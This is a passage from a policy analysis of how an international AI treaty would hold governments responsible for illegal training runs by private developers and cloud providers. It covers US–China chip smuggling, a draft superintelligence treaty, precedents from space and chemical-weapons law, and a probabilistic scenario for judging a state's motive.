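The American allegations go beyond Beijing tolerating the trade. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that Lui had sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology. The prosecutors who spoke beside him said only that the servers went to China. Rozhavsky may have had evidence that a state body was the buyer, or he may have been speaking loosely, since many large Chinese companies belong to the state. The military ties of Megaspeed's alleged customers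 also suggest state involvement, but they are just as vague. If state bodies did buy the servers, Beijing's position would resemble that of the security bureaus that bought stolen files from freelance hackers, except that Beijing had made no promise about chips.

Smuggling into China is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if China joined a treaty. At present the United States has to stop the trade alone, from the selling side. If China wanted the agreement to work, its customs officers could look for the servers and its power companies could report new data centres, and much less would get through. But if it meant to cheat, it would leave things as they are, and Washington could expect roughly what happens now, which is that it finds some of the trade a year or more late.

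Beijing appears to have strong control over China's AI developers when it chooses to use it. Since August 2023, companies whose publicly available AI services can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying a legal chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Regulators could presumably tell the same companies not to buy smuggled chips.

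Those powers have the same limit as the order to Anthropic. Registration covers services open to the public, so a company need not register a model that it trains and keeps to itself. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so Beijing would have to act before release. And some of the buyers in the American cases may belong to the army or to state companies, which an internet regulator cannot discipline.

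### The five questions for chips and models

No public evidence shows that China's leaders told anyone to smuggle chips. In the American cases, the alleged instructions came from brokers, company executives and customers in China, and no one has yet proved whether any of those customers was acting for the state. The Commerce Department openly issued the order to withdraw Anthropic's models.

The US government knew in general that chips were reaching China well before it could name the people responsible. It also knew that Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, but did not require licences for most of these rentals until November 2026. The smuggling was a failure of enforcement, while the rentals are better described as a trade the government permitted for years, partly because it wanted American technology in foreign data centres.

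Brokers and sellers made money, and Chinese developers gained computing power they could not buy legally. American companies also gained, because a server brings its manufacturer the same revenue whether it ends up in China or stays in Malaysia. This weakens the incentive to check large customers closely, which is a reason not to leave the checking entirely to sellers.

The smugglers allegedly hid from the manufacturer's compliance staff and from American inspectors. Nothing in the charges suggests they needed to hide from Chinese officials, and Karl Lee did not need to either.

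Exposure of the smuggling led to arrests, one guilty plea in the largest case, and new licence requirements for the countries the smugglers had used. Two of the four men charged in that case are still beyond prosecutors' reach. Chips are worth more in China than elsewhere as long as the controls hold, so other brokers have a reason to take the smugglers' place. BIS may not learn how much the new requirements have reduced smuggling until investigators uncover the next case.

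## How draft AI agreements treat private developers and cloud providers

The U.S. government enforces its chip controls for its own reasons and has no duty to other governments to do so. An AI treaty would create that duty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. No government has adopted the draft, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

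The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections.

### What a government would owe for its companies

Article IV contains the main duty concerning private developers. Each government agrees not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that much compute in training, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Leading developers would therefore have to give up a large part of their business, and they would press their governments to ignore violations.

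Smaller runs would also need permission. Before anyone starts a run above 10²² FLOP, the government would have to send the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then both have to approve the run in writing.

It is not clear what "permit" means. A government that doesn't know about a run has not permitted it in the ordinary sense, so the clause may only require due diligence, and a diligent government that misses an illegal run would not be in breach. But under Article I each government also "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders. A government has not prevented a run that was completed, so on this reading it would be in breach however diligent it was, just as a hidden CFC-11 workshop puts China in breach of the Montreal Protocol. A real treaty would have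 to specify whether due diligence is enough.

The draft assumes that governments will miss some runs. A government that discovers a run above the limits must report it to the technical body and halt it, and the run may resume only if the body agrees. If officials learn of a breach and do nothing, their failure to enforce the limits starts to become toleration of the breach.

Much of the monitoring would take place in data centres. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government has declared and that inspectors can enter. Owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Compute providers would therefore house more of the world's AI chips.

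Those providers might have to declare the jobs that their chips run, and the technical body could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. The draft does not require providers to find out who their customers are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found customer checks by compute providers in only two, and this draft is not one of them. Inspectors can often tell what a chip is doing without knowing who rented it, but they would need the customer's name to learn who was behind an illegal run.

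Article IX requires each government to create or empower an agency to police forbidden research, meaning work that would make AI models more capable or cheaper to train, or would undermine the inspections. The agency would tell researchers what is forbidden, punish violators and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to know many of them. But the article covers only research, and the draft names no domestic agency to police training runs, even though a company can break the FLOP limit using well-known methods.

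Article X would protect whistleblowers, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. They could report anonymously to the technical body, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them. Governments would have to offer them and their families asylum, and retaliation would be a breach. Whistleblowers could supply evidence that measurements cannot. For example, an engineer at a cloud company may know whether a customer or a ministry asked for a run. The protections therefore create a greater risk of exposure for a government that ordered the run than for one that overlooked it.

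The commentary also covers a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Article VIII forbids governments to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research, so each of the three governments must stop the part that happens under its jurisdiction and cannot use the involvement of the other two as an excuse.

That rule again covers research but not training runs. Under Article IV, the three governments could argue about whether the company, the employee or the cloud operator had conducted an illegal run. The country with the chips could hardly avoid responsibility, because it must halt any such run it discovers. The company's home country might try to avoid it, but would have less room to argue if Article IV included Article VIII's list of forbidden help.

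### Penalties that ignore motive

If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offending country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Protective Actions are measures to stop dangerous AI development directly, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

None of these measures depends on whether the government ordered the breach. Article XII allows Protective Actions on credible evidence that "a State or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The evidence doesn't have to show the actor's aim, because under Article II any unapproved development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

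There are good reasons to ignore motive. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a rogue start-up is as urgent a problem as an army. Motive also takes too long to establish. Thirty years after the ring-magnet sale, outsiders still do not know who in China approved it. And if private breaches carried lighter consequences, a government that wanted to cheat would do it through a company. Critics of the International Court of Justice's effective control test say it lets governments avoid responsibility in a similar way, by acting through armed groups.

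The strongest reason to consider motive is that governments have to report the runs they find, and each report is evidence that the government failed to prevent one. If sanctions can follow regardless of fault, officials may prefer not to look very hard, or may shut a run down without reporting it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government can report its own breach and receive help, but the draft gives it no such protection. A foreign strike on a data centre that the local police were about to close could also start a war over a breach that both governments wanted to end.

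The draft leaves some room to consider a government's motive. Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate", and a strike is hardly necessary if the host government is already cutting the power. The Council could also choose the mildest measure on its list. But it decides by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, each can block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it. Under the AI draft, a government that faces a veto can still act alone, with anything from trade restrictions to air strikes, but it would have to judge the other side's intentions quickly and by itself.

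It would be better to decide on shutdowns and penalties separately. An illegal run has to be stopped no matter who is behind it, so motive should not affect the order to cut the power. Penalties against the government can wait for evidence of what officials knew, and should be lighter if those officials reported the run themselves.

### Precedents from space and chemical weapons

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. The state must authorise its companies' activities and supervise them continuously. If a company's satellite breaks the treaty, an accuser need not show that the government directed the company or was careless.

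This works because there are few space companies and rockets are hard to launch unnoticed, so a government can license each mission. It works less well when a company, its staff and its launch site are in different countries. The treaty makes "the appropriate State" responsible for supervision but contains no rule for identifying that state.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires each government to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states, and to make doing so a crime. The criminal law must also cover its citizens abroad. Each government sets up a national authority as a contact point and tells the treaty's organisation which laws and other measures it has adopted. Outsiders can then check compliance partly by reading the statutes, although a government with an excellent statute may have no inspectors to enforce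 it. Missing laws are easy to prove, as the United States found when it beat China at the WTO over written rules but not over lax policing.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting private industry under a treaty. The United States had ratified the convention in 1997, so even a willing government needed time to make its companies' duties enforceable. The draft AI treaty gives governments 120 days to find their larger chip clusters and move them into declared facilities.

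| Text | What a government owes for private actors | What an accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Responsibility for their activities, with authorisation and continuing supervision | That a national activity broke the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Criminal laws and a national authority | That the laws or other measures are missing or inadequate |
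| Scher and colleagues' draft, Article IV | Not to permit runs above the limits, and to report and halt those it discovers | Unclear: that a run happened, or that the government could have prevented it |

An AI agreement could use both models. The largest developers resemble space companies because they are few, their data centres are easy to find and a government can license each large training run. It would therefore be reasonable to hold governments responsible for these companies' breaches without proof of fault. Smaller firms that rent a few hundred chips are more like chemical dealers. For them, a treaty might require clear criminal laws, a named agency and customer records at every cloud company. A government's compliance would then depend on whether it had enforced these requirements diligently.

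### Hostile states and small firms

Most research on verifying AI agreements focuses on the first group, or the governments behind it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that states will be closely involved in major AI projects and may spend billions of dollars to evade inspection. They therefore want checks that make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. They leave weaker adversaries and domestic regulation to later work, but note that many of the same tools would help there.

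Designing monitors to withstand intelligence agencies is sensible, since a monitor that an agency cannot defeat will also resist a start-up. However, even a perfect monitor covers only the chips it is attached to. The difficulty with small firms is that there are many of them, and those enforcing a treaty designed to monitor a few state projects may not know where to find them.

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how more actors become able to break the rules, and in smaller buildings, as dangerous AI takes less computing power to build. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips. They argue that the third fails first.

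A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

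Which of these sites matter depends on the limit chosen. The four proposals in their comparison that ban large runs outright set the limit at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. If an H100 achieves 40 percent of its top speed, as assumed for the American remote-access rule, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would take about 320 of them, and reaching 10²⁷ would take about 320,000, which only a very large company or a state could assemble.

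A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it may stop covering the models that matter as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach now would take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. This is why their draft bans research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. If the research ban slowed the trend, it would also slow the growth in the number of possible violators.

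Most of the new violators would presumably be companies, so as their number grew, a given illegal run would become less likely to have a government behind it. A government that wanted to cheat could also more easily blame a company. Koopmanschap and Barten do not study how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after they detect a violation.

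### The US–China dialogue of 2026

So far the two governments have discussed something much more modest than the draft. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, noted that the last official talks had been two years earlier.

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented private misuse as a problem shared with China. He said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of AI models, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. He added that everything American companies had done with the government so far was voluntary.

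On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). After the presidents met later that week, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

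As announced, this is a political commitment to talk and does not limit training. A notification channel could still become an early version of the draft's duty to report illegal training runs. Its value would depend on what each government knows about its own companies. A government that relies on voluntary cooperation may have nothing to report because a developer has told it nothing, and the other side could easily mistake the government's silence for concealment.

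It may also be hard to find the right official to contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, finds that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI safety but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. If Beijing were slow to answer an American warning, the cause might be a dispute between ministries. This is a reason to name a responsible agency in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

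IFP, an American think tank, wants the dialogue to go further and recommends using it to prepare verification measures. It also reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) say distrust remains a serious obstacle and mention American accusations of AI theft.

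In November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers on how governments can turn broad safety goals into specific claims that others can check. The researchers discuss three complementary approaches, oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the available methods vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. A claim such as "this data centre ran no training job above the limit" is a good candidate for such verification, but "the ministry did not know about the job" is much harder to check because the evidence is in people's memories and private messages.

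### An illegal run on a commercial cloud

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and a customer has rented 1,000 H100s from a commercial cloud company in one of the two Council countries. The company has declared that the chips are running an old model to answer users' questions, but they are actually training a new one. Under the assumptions above, they perform about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP a day and cross the legal limit on day 29. On day 40, an engineer notices far more traffic between the chips than an old model would need and alerts the other Council country.

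The accusing country notifies the host government, the head of the technical body and the Council. The host has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves one, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The host can use its seat on the Council to refuse the inspection, but everybody will know that it did.

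These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar explanation, but they are long by computing standards. If nobody stops the run, it will perform another 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in five days, which is more than the draft allows for retraining an existing model. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could go from zero to the legal limit in about seven hours, so an illegal run there could finish a day before the host had to acknowledge the complaint. The host should therefore halt the job before investigating.

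The deadlines are more useful for identifying the kind of breach. By the fifth day, a government acting in good faith should be able to name the customer, show who paid, say when its officials first heard of the run, identify who made the false declaration, and show that the chips have stopped.

The accuser can use probabilities to decide how much such a reply should change its mind. Suppose that before the host responds, it puts the chance of an ordered breach at 20 percent, a tolerated breach at 30 percent and an enforcement failure at 50 percent. These numbers only illustrate the method. Suppose also that a government that ordered the run would cooperate promptly with probability 0.1, one that tolerated it with probability 0.3, and one that had failed to prevent it with probability 0.8. If the host cooperates, the chance that it ordered the run becomes

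(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.51 ≈ 4%

That is a large change, but it depends on the assumption that a cheating government would rarely cooperate. If it would imitate an innocent one with probability 0.6, the result is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.61 ≈ 20%

and the accuser has learned almost nothing about whether the host ordered the run. Taking all three kinds of government together, the chance of cooperation is now 0.61. A government that ordered the run is about as likely to cooperate as that average, so seeing it cooperate does not count for or against an order.

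| Kind of breach | Before the reply | After cooperation, if a government that ordered the run rarely imitates it | After cooperation, if it does so with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Tolerated | 30% | 18% | 15% |
| Enforcement failure | 50% | 78% | 66% |

(The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

A refusal to cooperate also doesn't prove that the government ordered the breach. Under the first set of assumptions, refusal raises the chance of an ordered breach to about 37 percent, so an accuser that treated it as proof would be wrong more often than right. The most likely explanation, at 43 percent, is that the government tolerated the breach. The remaining 20 percent is the chance that it failed to prevent the run and is now confused, embarrassed or protecting other secrets.

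### Responses that are costly to fake

A response is good evidence of innocence if it would hurt a guilty government much more than an innocent one. The total harm matters less. For example, giving up the 1,000 chips would hurt either kind of government about equally, so the host's willingness to do it reveals little. Requiring it may still be a sensible penalty.

A government that is deliberately cheating can respond in several ways that look impressive but require it to give up little. A minister can condemn the training run, and the police can arrest a manager who was following orders. Even shutting the run down loses the government little if the model is nearly finished or the work can continue elsewhere. Handing over the trained model is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems, even though the model is what a guilty government wanted, because anyone can copy it first and no inspector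 can prove that all the copies are gone.

Records from before the complaint are harder to fake. The cloud company has bills and job logs, its bank has records of the customer's payments, and the electricity supplier has records of the building's power use. A government that wanted to hide its role would have to falsify all of these consistently within five days, with help from people who might talk. This would be easier if it had set up a false customer from the start, so inspectors should trace the payments past the first company named. They might have to trace them through many more, as Lee's many front companies show.

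A guilty government takes an even greater risk by letting foreign inspectors interview engineers privately and letting the engineers and their families leave the country. If a ministry ordered the run, somebody at the cloud company or the customer probably knows, and the draft would entitle that person to asylum. An innocent government risks much less, though it may lose some commercial secrets.

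Suppose a government would allow such interviews with probability 0.05 if it had ordered the run, 0.15 if it had tolerated it, and 0.6 if it had merely failed to prevent it. If the host government agrees to the interviews, the chance that it ordered the breach falls from the 20 percent in the last column to about 2 percent. This treats the interviews as separate evidence from the earlier cooperation. The fall would be smaller if only two or three trusted people had known of the order, because the government could then allow interviews with everyone else at little risk.

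Continued access also becomes harder to fake over time. A government can cooperate for a week, but if it ordered the training run because it wanted the model, it will want to resume, and every month of foreign inspection makes that harder. This resembles going back to the monitoring stations after the CFC-11 exposure, except that inspectors have to stay on site because a restarted run leaves no trace in the air.

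An innocent government might refuse any of these requests because the same data centre also holds military files or patients' records, or because politicians at home object to foreigners questioning citizens. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the interviews and the release of records after every illegal run. Agreeing to them would then no longer look like a confession, and refusing would look more suspicious.
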